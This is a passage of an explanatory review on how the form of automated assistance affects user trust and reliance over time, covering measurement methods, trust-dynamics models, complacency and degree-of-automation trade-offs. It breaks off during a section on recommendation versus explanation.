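# How the form of automated assistance affects user trust and reliance over time

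## What do trust, reliance and the form of assistance mean, and how are they measured?

Automated decision aids help a person judge a situation or choose an action, but leave the final choice to that person. Examples include collision warnings in cars, diagnostic software in hospitals and chatbots that answer medical questions. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied how much people trust such systems and how often they follow them. Some of this research concerns the form of assistance, meaning how a system presents its findings. The form can vary while the system's accuracy stays the same, and it may affect how a person treats the system's advice later.

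*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) describes three kinds of robot report for a simulated task in which a robot checks a building for gunmen before a person enters. The person then chooses between light armour, which is quick, and heavy armour, which is slow but safe. The shortest report contained only a verdict (gunmen present or absent) and an armour recommendation. The middle one added a bar with the robot's sensor reading, and the fullest also added seven thermal images from inside the building. The robot was equally accurate in all three, but the longer reports gave the person more information for judging its advice. With the shortest report, the person could only accept or reject the recommendation. A sensor reading just above the threshold suggests that the verdict is uncertain. The images let the person overrule the robot based on evidence, but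 looking through them takes time.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the dominant definition of trust in this field: a person's attitude that a system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. In Lee and See's model, beliefs ("this robot missed gunmen twice") shape this attitude ("I don't trust it much"), the attitude shapes an intention ("I'll wear heavy armour whatever it reports"), and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow.

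Reliance is the behaviour of using the system's output or leaving the system to act. Compliance is narrower and means acting on a recommendation or alert when the system issues one. Alarm researchers use "reliance" differently, to mean taking no precaution while the alarm is silent, and "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for that. Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right.

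Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See add a second requirement, resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time by day and 65% by night, and its user expects 80% at all hours. The user's trust is about right on average, but its resolution is poor, so they will trust the aid too much at night.

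In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley called the two ways reliance goes wrong misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation, commonly caused by false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and undermined their benefits. One proposed mechanism behind misuse is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information. People with this bias either act on a wrong suggestion or miss a problem that the system failed to flag. Counting the wrong recommendations people accept does not by itself demonstrate the bias,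 because people may also accept them when they are in a hurry.

### What can vary in the form of assistance

The three armour reports differ in how much information they give. Akash and colleagues use the term "transparency" for the amount and usefulness of the information that the person receives.

A system can also help at different stages of a task. Akash and colleagues use an older four-stage scheme, in which a system can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry it out. The robot could send back a camera feed, mark the human shapes in it, recommend heavy armour, or lock the building's doors by itself. They argue that well-calibrated trust matters more for the last two stages, because the person then mostly accepts or rejects what the system proposes or does. Help with gathering and analysis can improve on unaided performance even when it is 70% reliable.

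Advice can appear with the problem or only after the person has given a first answer. It can include a confidence level ("90% sure") or leave it out. The wording can also vary. Lee and See cite work in which software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, while software that used softer phrases such as "Perhaps you should do this" tended to appeal to submissive users.

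These features overlap, which makes experiments harder to interpret. The sensor bar adds information, but it also conveys confidence to someone who knows the threshold. Comparing the robot with and without the bar therefore cannot show which of the two caused any difference in trust or reliance.

### Measuring trust

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts measures of trust into self-report, behaviour and physiological signals. Most studies use self-report, usually a questionnaire.

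The 12-item Trust in Automation Scale is a common measure of trust and has a three-item short form. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent AI use, reports that scores on both versions changed when experimenters varied how trustworthy the system was, and that the short form predicted people's intention to rely on it. This is decent validation, but it doesn't show that scores predict actual reliance.

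Other scales divide trust differently. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) compares several instruments, including one with eight dimensions, among them attachment and faith. Another has three dimensions (confidence, reliability and global trust) and treats intended reliance as a separate outcome. A rival definition, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable, which is an intention rather than an attitude. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) points out that many surveys mix questions about attitudes and intentions. Total scores from these surveys therefore combine the two.

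Even a clean trust score is hard to interpret. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, tried to attach plain meanings to scores on a nine-item questionnaire. They showed 711 people a video about police facial recognition and 227 people a video about biometric payment. Everyone filled in the questionnaire and then picked one of seven descriptions, from "I trust it completely" to "I completely do not trust it". In the payment study, the scores did not separate all the neighbouring descriptions, and the team merged the seven into four. Beltrão and colleagues treat complete trust as a possible warning sign rather than the target. Because participants had only watched a video, the scores measure people's trust in a system before they use it.

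To track changes in trust, researchers often ask for a single rating after each trial. One question is quick enough to repeat dozens of times, but researchers have no other items to check the answer against. Repeating the question also interrupts the task and may make people think about trust when they otherwise would not. Akash and colleagues consider constant questioning impractical for a system that has to adapt in real time, and instead infer the person's state from compliance and response time.

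Response time is also ambiguous. Akash and colleagues interpret slow responses as a sign of high workload. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, reports that in dual-task settings people usually respond faster with a system they trust and can slow down with one they distrust. A slow response to the seven-image report could reflect distrust, high workload or time spent looking at the images.

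### Measuring reliance

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement rate, the share of all decisions in which the person's final answer matches the advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that agreement does not distinguish reliance from cases in which the person would have reached the same answer alone.

The usual remedy has two steps. The person gives a first answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. This yields the switch rate:

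$$\text{switch rate} = \frac{\text{disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer}}{\text{all first answers that disagree with the system}}$$

For numerical estimates, researchers measure reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses 100, sees a recommendation of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

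An invented example shows how much both rates can leave out. Users A and B face the same 20 yes-or-no decisions with the same system. Their first answers are identical, and 14 of them are right. The system is also right 14 times.

| First answer | Advice | Decisions | A's final answer matches the advice | B's final answer matches the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 10 | 10 | 10 |
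| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | 20 | 17 | 17 |

Users A and B both have an agreement rate of 85%. Each initially disagrees with the system 8 times and switches to its answer 5 times, a switch rate of 62.5%. But A gives up four right answers for wrong advice and accepts only one of the system's four corrections. A finishes with 11 right answers, fewer than the 14 that A or the system would have managed alone, while B finishes with 17. Neither rate shows this difference, because neither is calculated using the correct answers.

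von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use a pair of ratios, first proposed by Schemmer and colleagues, that do contain it. Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the first answer is wrong and the advice is right, and is the share in which the person switches. A scores 1/4 and B scores 4/4. Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the first answer is right and the advice is wrong, and is the share in which the person holds firm. A scores 0/4 and B scores 3/4. The ideal is 1 on both. The 12 decisions in which the first answer already matched the advice drop out, since they cannot show whether the person relied on the system or on their own judgment.

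The two-step method makes people think before they see advice by requiring a first answer. This requirement is itself a form of assistance (a kind of "cognitive forcing"), so findings from the method may not carry over to a product that shows its advice immediately.

The first answer may also stop being independent of the AI over time. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people classify diseases with AI help and noticed that repeated interactions with the AI could influence the answers people gave before seeing its next piece of advice. If someone has fully learned to answer as the system does, their first answers will already match its advice, and their switch rate will show no reliance even though the system has shaped every answer.

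### Why trust and reliance come apart

Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An overloaded operator may follow a system they distrust because they have no time to check it. Another may trust the system but leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on self-confidence. A user who expects the aid to be right 80% of the time and themselves 95% will reasonably overrule it.

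Risk can separate the two completely, and the armour task shows how. A search takes 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, and an injury in light armour costs another 20. Half the buildings contain gunmen and the robot is right 70% of the time. After a report of "absent", the chance of gunmen is therefore 30%, and the expected time in light armour is

$$3 + 0.3 \times 20 = 9 \text{ seconds},$$

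which is worse than 7. A person with perfectly calibrated trust and only the bare verdict to go on should reject every light-armour recommendation. Seven in ten of those rejections would count as under-reliance. The labels describe single outcomes, and a run of bad ones need not mean bad judgment.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the correlation between trust and dependence on automation across people and found it quite low on average, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. However, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites one study that found a strong relationship, and another, with a conversational assistant, whose authors called the mismatch they found the "trust reliance paradox".

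The form of assistance can affect trust without much changing reliance. In a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke, information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice (described in Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023, *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*).

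Even when trust and reliance correlate weakly across people, one person's reliance may still rise and fall with their own trust. Testing this requires measuring both repeatedly in the same person, because people differ in skill, caution and self-confidence, and these differences can hide the effect of trust when researchers compare one person with another.

### The dispute over measures

Reviewers in 2026 agree that trust scores do not show whether people rely on assistance well. *Beyond AI Literacy* recommends distinguishing trust, reliance and dependency because a high or low trust score alone cannot establish good judgment. There is less agreement on what to measure instead. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, examined 22 experiments and found three competing approaches. Ten studies take a "traditional" view, comparing only the advice and the final answer.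 Another ten take an "appropriateness" view, counting only cases where either the user's first answer or the advice was correct, but not both. Two take a "dominance" view, assessing whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision.

The choice of view changes the measured rate of over-reliance. For user B in the table, the system was wrong six times and B ended up with the wrong answer in three of those cases, so the traditional view gives a rate of 50%. The appropriateness view excludes the two cases in which B was wrong from the start. In one of the remaining four, B switched from a right answer to a wrong one, which gives 25%. Raees and Papangelis also list a formula that divides such switches by all initial disagreements, and it gives 12.5%. The terms differ too. Dropping a wrong answer for right advice is "correct AI reliance" on the appropriateness view and "beneficial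 over-reliance" on the dominance view. Two papers that each report a fall in "over-reliance" may therefore have measured different things.

All of these measures are harder to apply to conversational systems. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a person working with a language model often has no first answer to record and no single recommendation to accept. The person may keep the model's outline, reject two of its facts and adopt its framing without noticing. The team suggests measuring how much of the model's text remains in the final draft, how its influence develops from turn to turn, and whether people check sources.

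Ibrahim and colleagues also propose judging reliance by outcomes, so that users over-rely when they rely on the model and fail to reach their goal. This measure is useful where no answer key exists, as with career advice. But it can class users as over-reliant when they were only unlucky, much as the armour labels do, and the consequences of career advice may take weeks to appear.

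## How does trust change from one interaction to the next?

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray tracked people's trust and reliance from trial to trial in a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. Operators could leave the plant's controllers on automatic or run them by hand. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) reports that each operator in the 1992 experiment completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. In some trials, a fault made a control deliver more or less than the operator had set.

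Lee and Moray then fitted an equation that predicts each trust rating from the previous one and from recent events. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the coefficients. Multiplied out, the equation is

$$T_t = 0.570\,T_{t-1} - 0.740\,F_t + 0.296\,F_{t-1} + 0.062\,P_t - 0.013\,P_{t-1}$$

Here $T$ is trust, $P$ is performance as a percentage of the best possible, and $F$ is a code for the size of the fault, from 0 (no fault) to 4 (off by 35%). An operator carries 57% of their previous trust into the next trial, whatever happens. The largest fault takes about 3 points off trust in the trial where it occurs. If the fault has gone by the next trial, trust is only about half a point lower than it would have been. If it persists, the loss grows to about 3.5 points and levels off near 4.1. (These figures leave out any drop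 in performance that the fault causes, which would lower trust further.)

Including values from further back did not improve the fit, and Moray told Raeth and Reising that those from two or three trials earlier only added noise. The equation describes this one plant well, but it is hardly a general theory of trust. With perfect performance and no faults, its trust value settles at 11.4, above the scale's maximum of 10. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also object that it does not explain why trust should be a linear sum of these quantities.

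### Trust compared with self-confidence

Trust alone did not determine whether operators left the plant on automatic. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) also asked them to rate their confidence in controlling the plant by hand (self-confidence). A time-series model using trust, self-confidence and an individual bias for each operator explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in their use of the three automatic controllers. Some of that fit comes from the biases, which matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation in a later experiment.

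Gao and Lee turned the comparison into a model in 2006, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe. Leaving out random noise, it is

$$T_n = (1-s)\,T_{n-1} + s\,A_n \qquad C_n = (1-s)\,C_{n-1} + s\,M_n$$

where $T$ is trust, $C$ is self-confidence, $A$ is how capable the person currently believes the automation to be, and $M$ is how capable they believe themselves to be. The number $s$ sets how quickly new beliefs replace old attitudes. The person's preference for automation is $T_n - C_n$. Suppose an operator has a trust of 0.7 and a self-confidence of 0.8, and so works by hand. They then make a bad mistake and their self-confidence drops to 0.6. They now prefer the automation, although their trust in it has not changed at all.

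This helps explain why trust and reliance correlate so weakly across people. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) found that the gap between trust and self-confidence was related to automation use in three newer experiments, one on managing a warehouse and two on identifying hostile ships. How hard people felt they were working also mattered in the last experiment.

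### Three regularities and the Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, draw three regularities from earlier experiments:

- A person's trust depends strongly on what it was a moment before.
- Failures usually affect trust more than successes do.
- Trust settles as a person gains experience with the same system.

Their own model reproduces all three with two running tallies, $\alpha$ for good experiences and $\beta$ for bad ones. Together the tallies define a Beta distribution, a standard probability distribution for a quantity between 0 and 1. The predicted trust is its mean:

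$$\text{trust} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Each success increases $\alpha$ by a fixed amount $w^s$, and each failure increases $\beta$ by $w^f$. The starting values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ represent the person's attitude before the first interaction, and all four numbers can differ from person to person. The model has no term for the form of assistance.

In an invented example, a user starts with tallies of 6 and 4, adds 1 for a success and adds 3 for a failure.

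| History | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 5 successes | 11 | 4 | 0.73 |
| 5 successes, then a failure | 11 | 7 | 0.61 |
| 20 successes | 26 | 4 | 0.87 |
| 20 successes, then a failure | 26 | 7 | 0.79 |

One failure after five successes erases nearly all the trust they added. After 20 successes, the same failure lowers trust by only 0.08, because the tallies are larger and each new event counts for less. But the later failure takes longer to undo. The user needs 20 further successes to get back to 0.87, compared with 9 to get back to 0.73 after the earlier failure. In a different model, learned from people working with a robot, a failure lowers trust more when trust is higher.

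The model also gives the level at which trust settles. If the system succeeds with probability $r$, trust approaches

$$\frac{r\,w^s}{r\,w^s + (1-r)\,w^f}$$

For the invented user and a system that is right 90% of the time, this is 0.75. If trust here means the success rate the user expects, then a user who weights failures more heavily than successes never becomes calibrated.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a surveillance task. Participants controlled four drones with a joystick and also looked for threats in the drones' images, switching between two displays. The drones' alerts were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after each trial. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang took typical parameter values from the other 38 people, then adjusted them using the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating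 after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for OPTIMo, a model that infers trust partly from how often a person intervenes. The comparison put both of these models at a disadvantage, because Guo and Yang simplified them to use only the drones' performance.

The Beta model uses every past outcome, whereas in Lee and Moray's equation the effect of each outcome fades within a few trials. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-based Recommendations* provides some independent support for using the longer history. Its decision-tree model predicted trust better when some of its inputs became running totals of past outcomes, with the error falling from 0.72 to 0.66. Neither kind of model covers what people learn about particular situations, such as how to read a system's confidence scores.

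### Do failures really weigh more?

Trust can change more after a failure than after a success even when people give both the same weight. Suppose a person has a tally of 8 for successes and 2 for failures, and each new outcome adds 1 to its tally. A success raises their trust from 0.80 to 0.82, while a failure lowers it to 0.73. The failure moves trust four times as far because this person expected a success. The better test of whether people give failures extra weight is whether $w^f$ is larger than $w^s$ when researchers fit the model to people's ratings.

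Failures weighed more than successes for most of Guo and Yang's participants. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, ran a similar task with 130 people and a less accurate threat detector, which was right 62% to 70% of the time. Failures again weighed more on average (2.57 against 1.64), but mainly because of 25 people who hardly trusted the detector at all (6.48 against 0.43). In the largest group, with 91 people, failures weighed slightly less than successes (1.88 against 2.21). A distrustful minority may therefore account for most of the extra weight on failures, at least when the aid is wrong about a third of the time.

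### How people differ

Chung and Yang found these groups with k-means clustering, a procedure that divides people into a chosen number of groups with similar scores. They gave it two scores per person: the average of the logarithm of the person's trust, and the typical gap between the person's ratings and the Beta model's predictions. Three groups came out, as they had in Guo and Yang's data:

- 91 "Bayesian decision makers", with fairly high trust that the model predicted well
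- 25 "disbelievers", with low trust throughout
- 14 "oscillators", whose trust swung in ways the model could not follow

"Bayesian decision maker" is a generous label, because one of the two scores used to sort people is the model's own error, which groups the people it fits well by construction. People labelled oscillators may be reacting sensibly to something the model leaves out. Sorting on other features produces other groups. Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, sorted people watching an automated car by how their trust rose and fell, and settled on two groups. "Confident" people started with higher trust, lost it more slowly and had more trust during recovery than "skeptical" people.

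Personal characteristics may help predict which group a user will fall into. Chung and Yang surveyed their participants on 28 of them before the task, and the groups differed on seven. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic, expected less benefit from automation, and had the lowest expectation that it would be nearly perfect. Oscillators tended to be more extraverted and cheerful, and scored higher on intellect (wide interests and imagination) and on "masculinity", a measure of belief in distinct gender roles.

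A decision tree using the seven traits put 70% of a held-out test group in the right cluster. Calling everyone a Bayesian decision maker would do about as well, since 91 of the 130 people (70%) were in that cluster. The tree did pick out some disbelievers and oscillators, which a constant guess cannot do. But Chung and Yang chose the seven traits using all 130 people, including those in the test group, which makes the tree look more accurate than it would be with new users. A few early trust ratings are probably a better guide than a personality survey.

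### When reported beliefs do not move

All these models treat a rating as a direct reading of the person's attitude, an assumption that *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) shows to be unreliable. The paper reanalyses an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. On every trial, the person saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. This rating measures a belief about accuracy rather than trust itself, but in Lee and See's account such beliefs influence trust.

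Across the 7,200 trials, 67.3% of the reports did not change. Biswas and colleagues compared the changes with those that Bayes' rule prescribes. A slope of 1 would mean that reports changed as much as they should, and a slope of 0 would mean that feedback had no effect. The overall slope was 0.494, which suggests that people learn about half as much as they should from each outcome. Among the reports that changed, the slope was 0.949.

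People may learn from an interaction even when their reported trust stays the same. Suppose someone believes the AI is right 80% of the time, holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers, and reports in multiples of five. One success should raise the belief to 81.8%, so the report stays at 80. A second success raises it to 83.3%, and the report jumps to 85. The first change in belief doesn't appear in the reports, and the second appears as 5 points instead of 1.5. The slope of 0.949 therefore does not show that people learn almost perfectly whenever they update. People might also repeat a report because they are tired or feel that a small change isn't worth reporting.

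Rounding is a less convincing explanation for people whose reports never changed in 30 trials. Their beliefs started about as far from the AI's actual accuracy as everyone else's (off by an average of 0.295, compared with 0.305), and the feedback they saw was just as surprising. By the end of a task they were still off by 0.295, while the others had improved to 0.211. Either they failed to learn or they stopped using the scale to report what they had learned, but the data cannot show which.

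This also complicates the finding that trust settles. Reported trust changed on 36% to 37% of the first three trials in each task and on roughly 29% to 33% of later ones. The curve could flatten because people gain experience, as in the Beta model, or because they tire of using the slider. The studies behind the assumption of convergence also typically last only hours or days, as Renata and Lee point out in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*.

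### Early and late failures

Liu and colleagues showed people a recorded drive through ten road junctions and asked for a trust rating after each one. At some junctions the automated car braked late and hard. The first such junction lowered trust much more than the next one did, and trust then recovered more slowly than it had first grown. The Beta model produces both patterns. The first failure also came earlier in the drive, so the study cannot separate the effect of being first from the effect of coming early.

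A cleaner experiment would give two groups the same single failure at different points and compare their trust at the end. Existing models predict different results. In the Beta model, order doesn't affect the final level, so the invented user ends at 0.79 whether the failure comes before or after 20 successes. In Lee and Moray's equation, the effect of the early failure fades, so the group with the late failure should end with lower trust. If first impressions stick, the group with the early failure should end lower. Designers could use the result to decide whether making a system extra cautious with new users is worthwhile.

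### Complacency and the decision to stop checking

The Beta model also assumes that the user sees every failure. However, Muir and Moray (1996) found that the more operators trusted automation, the less they monitored it, and Lee's pasteurising operators checked untrusted controllers more often. A trusting user can therefore miss failures that should have lowered their trust. Patton calls this kind of over-reliance complacency.

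Suppose the invented user works with a system that is right 90% of the time. Their trust settles at 0.75 if they notice every failure. If they instead check only one answer in five and count every unchecked answer as a success, they notice failures on only 2% of trials, and their trust settles at 0.94 even though the system is no more accurate.

Rare failures after long reliability are the worst case. After 100 consecutive successes the user's trust is 0.96, and even a failure they notice lowers it only to 0.94. Yet the person may matter most during these rare failures. Bainbridge (1983) observed that in process plants, automation may handle normal operation while people deal with abnormal conditions, so more advanced control can make the human contribution more crucial.

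But checking less is not always a mistake. In Chung and Yang's study, disbelievers looked at the images themselves on 78% of trials, compared with 51% for Bayesian decision makers. The disbelievers were not significantly better at detecting threats, and they scored lower on the steering task, which they kept leaving to check the images. Their total score was 963 points, compared with 1,082 for the Bayesian decision makers, even though the detector was wrong about a third of the time. Judging whether someone is complacent therefore requires knowing what they lose by checking and how much harm a missed failure would do.

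Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, build a game-theoretic model around the cost of checking. They define trust as a behaviour, checking less often, rather than as an attitude. Users meet the same AI developer over several rounds. Some users always adopt the AI and never check, and some never adopt it. Others check every round and stop adopting if the AI proves unsafe. Users with a more trusting version of this strategy check every round until they have seen, say, three safe rounds in a row, and then check only a quarter of the time. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, they check 4.75 times on average instead of 10. Developers either pay extra to make their AI safe or save the money and risk a penalty. Users and developers then copy the strategies that earn their peers more.

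When checking is cheap, the strategies that build trust gradually do well. As it gets more expensive, users drift towards adopting blindly or not adopting at all. At an intermediate cost, one set of simulations goes round in cycles: developers behave safely, users stop checking, developers cut corners, and users start checking again. Bashir and colleagues find three long-run outcomes:

- Developers provide unsafe AI and nobody adopts it. This can last if unsafe AI leaves users worse off than having none.
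- Developers provide unsafe AI and everybody adopts it. This can last if even unsafe AI has some net benefit for users and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Developers provide safe AI and everybody adopts it. This can last if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

This model would represent assistance that makes advice easier to verify, such as the armour robot's thermal images, as a lower cost of checking. The model helps explain why people stop checking a system that has been good so far. But it contains no data from real users, and because the developers in it are either safe in every round or unsafe in every round, it cannot represent a good system that fails once after a long run of successes.

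## Does it matter whether the system informs, recommends or acts?

The harm from a rare failure depends partly on how much of the task the system had been doing. If a navigation system fails mid-trip, a driver who was following its map and choosing their own turns still knows roughly where they are, but a passenger in a car that chose the route and drove it may not. Researchers have tested this by varying how much of a task a system takes over and then making it fail.

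### Stages and degrees of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out the four stages mentioned earlier. A system can do a little or a lot at each stage. A hypothetical example is a hospital system that helps with a patient whose blood pressure is falling.

| Stage | A little automation | A lot of automation |
|---|---|---|
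| Gathering | The monitor displays every reading | The monitor displays only the readings it classes as abnormal |
| Analysing | The system plots the readings as a trend | The system gives a single diagnosis |
| Deciding | The system lists possible treatments | The system picks a treatment unless the doctor vetoes it |
| Acting | The pump loads the dose and waits for a nurse to press start | The pump starts the drug by itself |

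These choices are largely independent. The hospital could automate diagnosis completely and leave treatment to the doctor, or let the doctor diagnose and have the system choose the matching treatment.

Researchers call the overall amount of automation in a system its degree of automation. Other things being equal, one system has a higher degree than another if it does more at a given stage, helps at a later stage or covers more stages. These criteria can rank systems but not measure how much they differ, and they can't rank every pair. For example, if one system diagnoses by itself but leaves treatment to the doctor, and another only plots trends but picks the treatment, nobody can say which is more automated.

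### Better routine work, worse recovery

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and treated two conditions as tied unless they differed significantly. They calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1, and averaged it across experiments.

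| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

With more automation, people generally performed better while it worked but worse once they had to take over. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

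The workload result is the least certain because it fell short of the team's own threshold for statistical significance, and two experiments found strong effects in the opposite direction. Research on partly automated driving is also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found an unsuitable level of workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

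The correlations show how consistently the outcomes changed with automation, but not by how much. A tau of 1 could come from a difference of half a second. The situation awareness figure combines experiments that asked people about the state of the task with others that counted errors such as following wrong advice, which is over-reliance. The meta-analysis did not cover trust, so it cannot show whether people recovered badly because they had trusted the system too much or for some other reason, such as being out of practice.

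Slides hosted by NASA present transparency as a way to reduce the harm from failures. This is plausible, since a person who can see what the system is doing should find it easier to take over. Onnasch and her colleagues looked for such an effect of display design in the 18 experiments and did not find one, but they had too few experiments to rule it out.

### Does the trade-off hold for professionals?

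Most of the evidence comes from students who learned a laboratory task in a few hours. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and these four do not show a clear pattern:

- Airline pilots performed better in routine conditions with more automation.
- Air traffic controllers showed no effect on any of the six outcomes.
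- Active-duty military personnel showed no effect on routine performance or situation awareness.
- Military personnel routing drones, a task outside their expertise, performed worse in routine conditions with more automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that designers can use the scheme. They cite a report for the US aviation regulator on airlines that had given their pilots a fixed scale of automation levels. Several of these airlines later abandoned the scale because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off in combinations that don't fit a single scale. Wickens (2017) had argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others could address some of the concerns about its usefulness in design.

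In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested software that helped licensed crews work through test procedures for a nuclear power plant's pressure relief system. Using a full-scale simulator, they compared three degrees of automation with a manual version. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and they found no sign of the expected effects on workload or on performance after a failure.

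Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, objected that the simulated failure was in the plant, where a valve did not close, rather than in the software helping the crews, which kept working. An aid that still works should help people deal with a broken valve, and a more automated one might help more. They also objected that the situation awareness test asked which readings were important rather than what the readings currently were, and that the study did not measure routine performance. With eight crews in each condition, it might also have missed a real effect. Finally, the operators' ratings of how far automation left them "out of the loop" did fit the trade-off. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion.

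The objection about the valve is strong, because handling faults elsewhere with automation's help is different from coping when the automation itself fails. Even so, Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and that whether its findings apply to real work is an open issue. The trade-off is fairly well supported for novices on laboratory tasks, but nobody yet knows how large it is for professionals.

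### Wrong recommendations and missing information

Many researchers think the most dangerous step in automation is from helping people understand a situation to choosing an action for them. The meta-analysis seems to support this. In the six experiments that compared both kinds of help, more automation was correlated with better routine performance (0.68) and worse performance after a breakdown (−0.90). Onnasch and her colleagues suggest that people who choose their own actions keep track of the situation, which prepares them to take over.

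The −0.90 correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured how well people performed by hand after a breakdown, with correlations of −0.82 and −1, and Onnasch and Manzey worked on both. A breakdown also differs from a wrong recommendation because it leaves people to work without the aid, rather than giving them something wrong to follow.

There is still a good argument that wrong recommendations do more harm than wrong information. If the hospital monitor shows a false reading, the doctor has to connect it to a diagnosis and then to a treatment, and may notice along the way that the patient looks well. If the system recommends a drug, the doctor can accept it in one step without looking at any readings. One of the six studies, Sarter and Schroeder's 2001 experiment with airline pilots, fits this argument because more automation improved performance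 in routine conditions but worsened it when the automation failed.

Missing information may be harder to catch than a bad recommendation, because a doctor can't question a reading that the monitor has hidden. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes an experiment on this in simulated air traffic control. A simple aid highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict, and people could also have help from a more automated aid. When only the more automated aid failed, reliable highlighting could help people notice. But when the highlighting failed, the share of people who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher if it failed alone and 15 points higher if both aids failed. Participants had apparently relied on the highlighting to choose where to look.

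A recommendation is not always riskier than an aid that directs people's attention. People catch a wrong recommendation more easily when they can view the evidence independently, and an aid that directs their attention can keep them from doing so.

Keeping the last step for the person can also help. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets, and either the pilot or the computer controlled the firing of the weapon. Pilots who kept control responded faster on a separate monitoring task, perhaps because they stayed more engaged, but the result does not show that they would have caught a wrongly identified target.

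### Recommendation, explanation or nudge

*User Reliance on AI Support for Collaborative Partner Selection* (Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues, 2026) compares informing with recommending when the adviser is an AI. In the experiment, 397 people in the UK described their ideal partner for two tasks, a money game that rewarded mutual trust and a set of intelligence-test puzzles. They weighted four traits (competence, trustworthiness, sociability and attractiveness), saw the AI's input, and then gave final weights.

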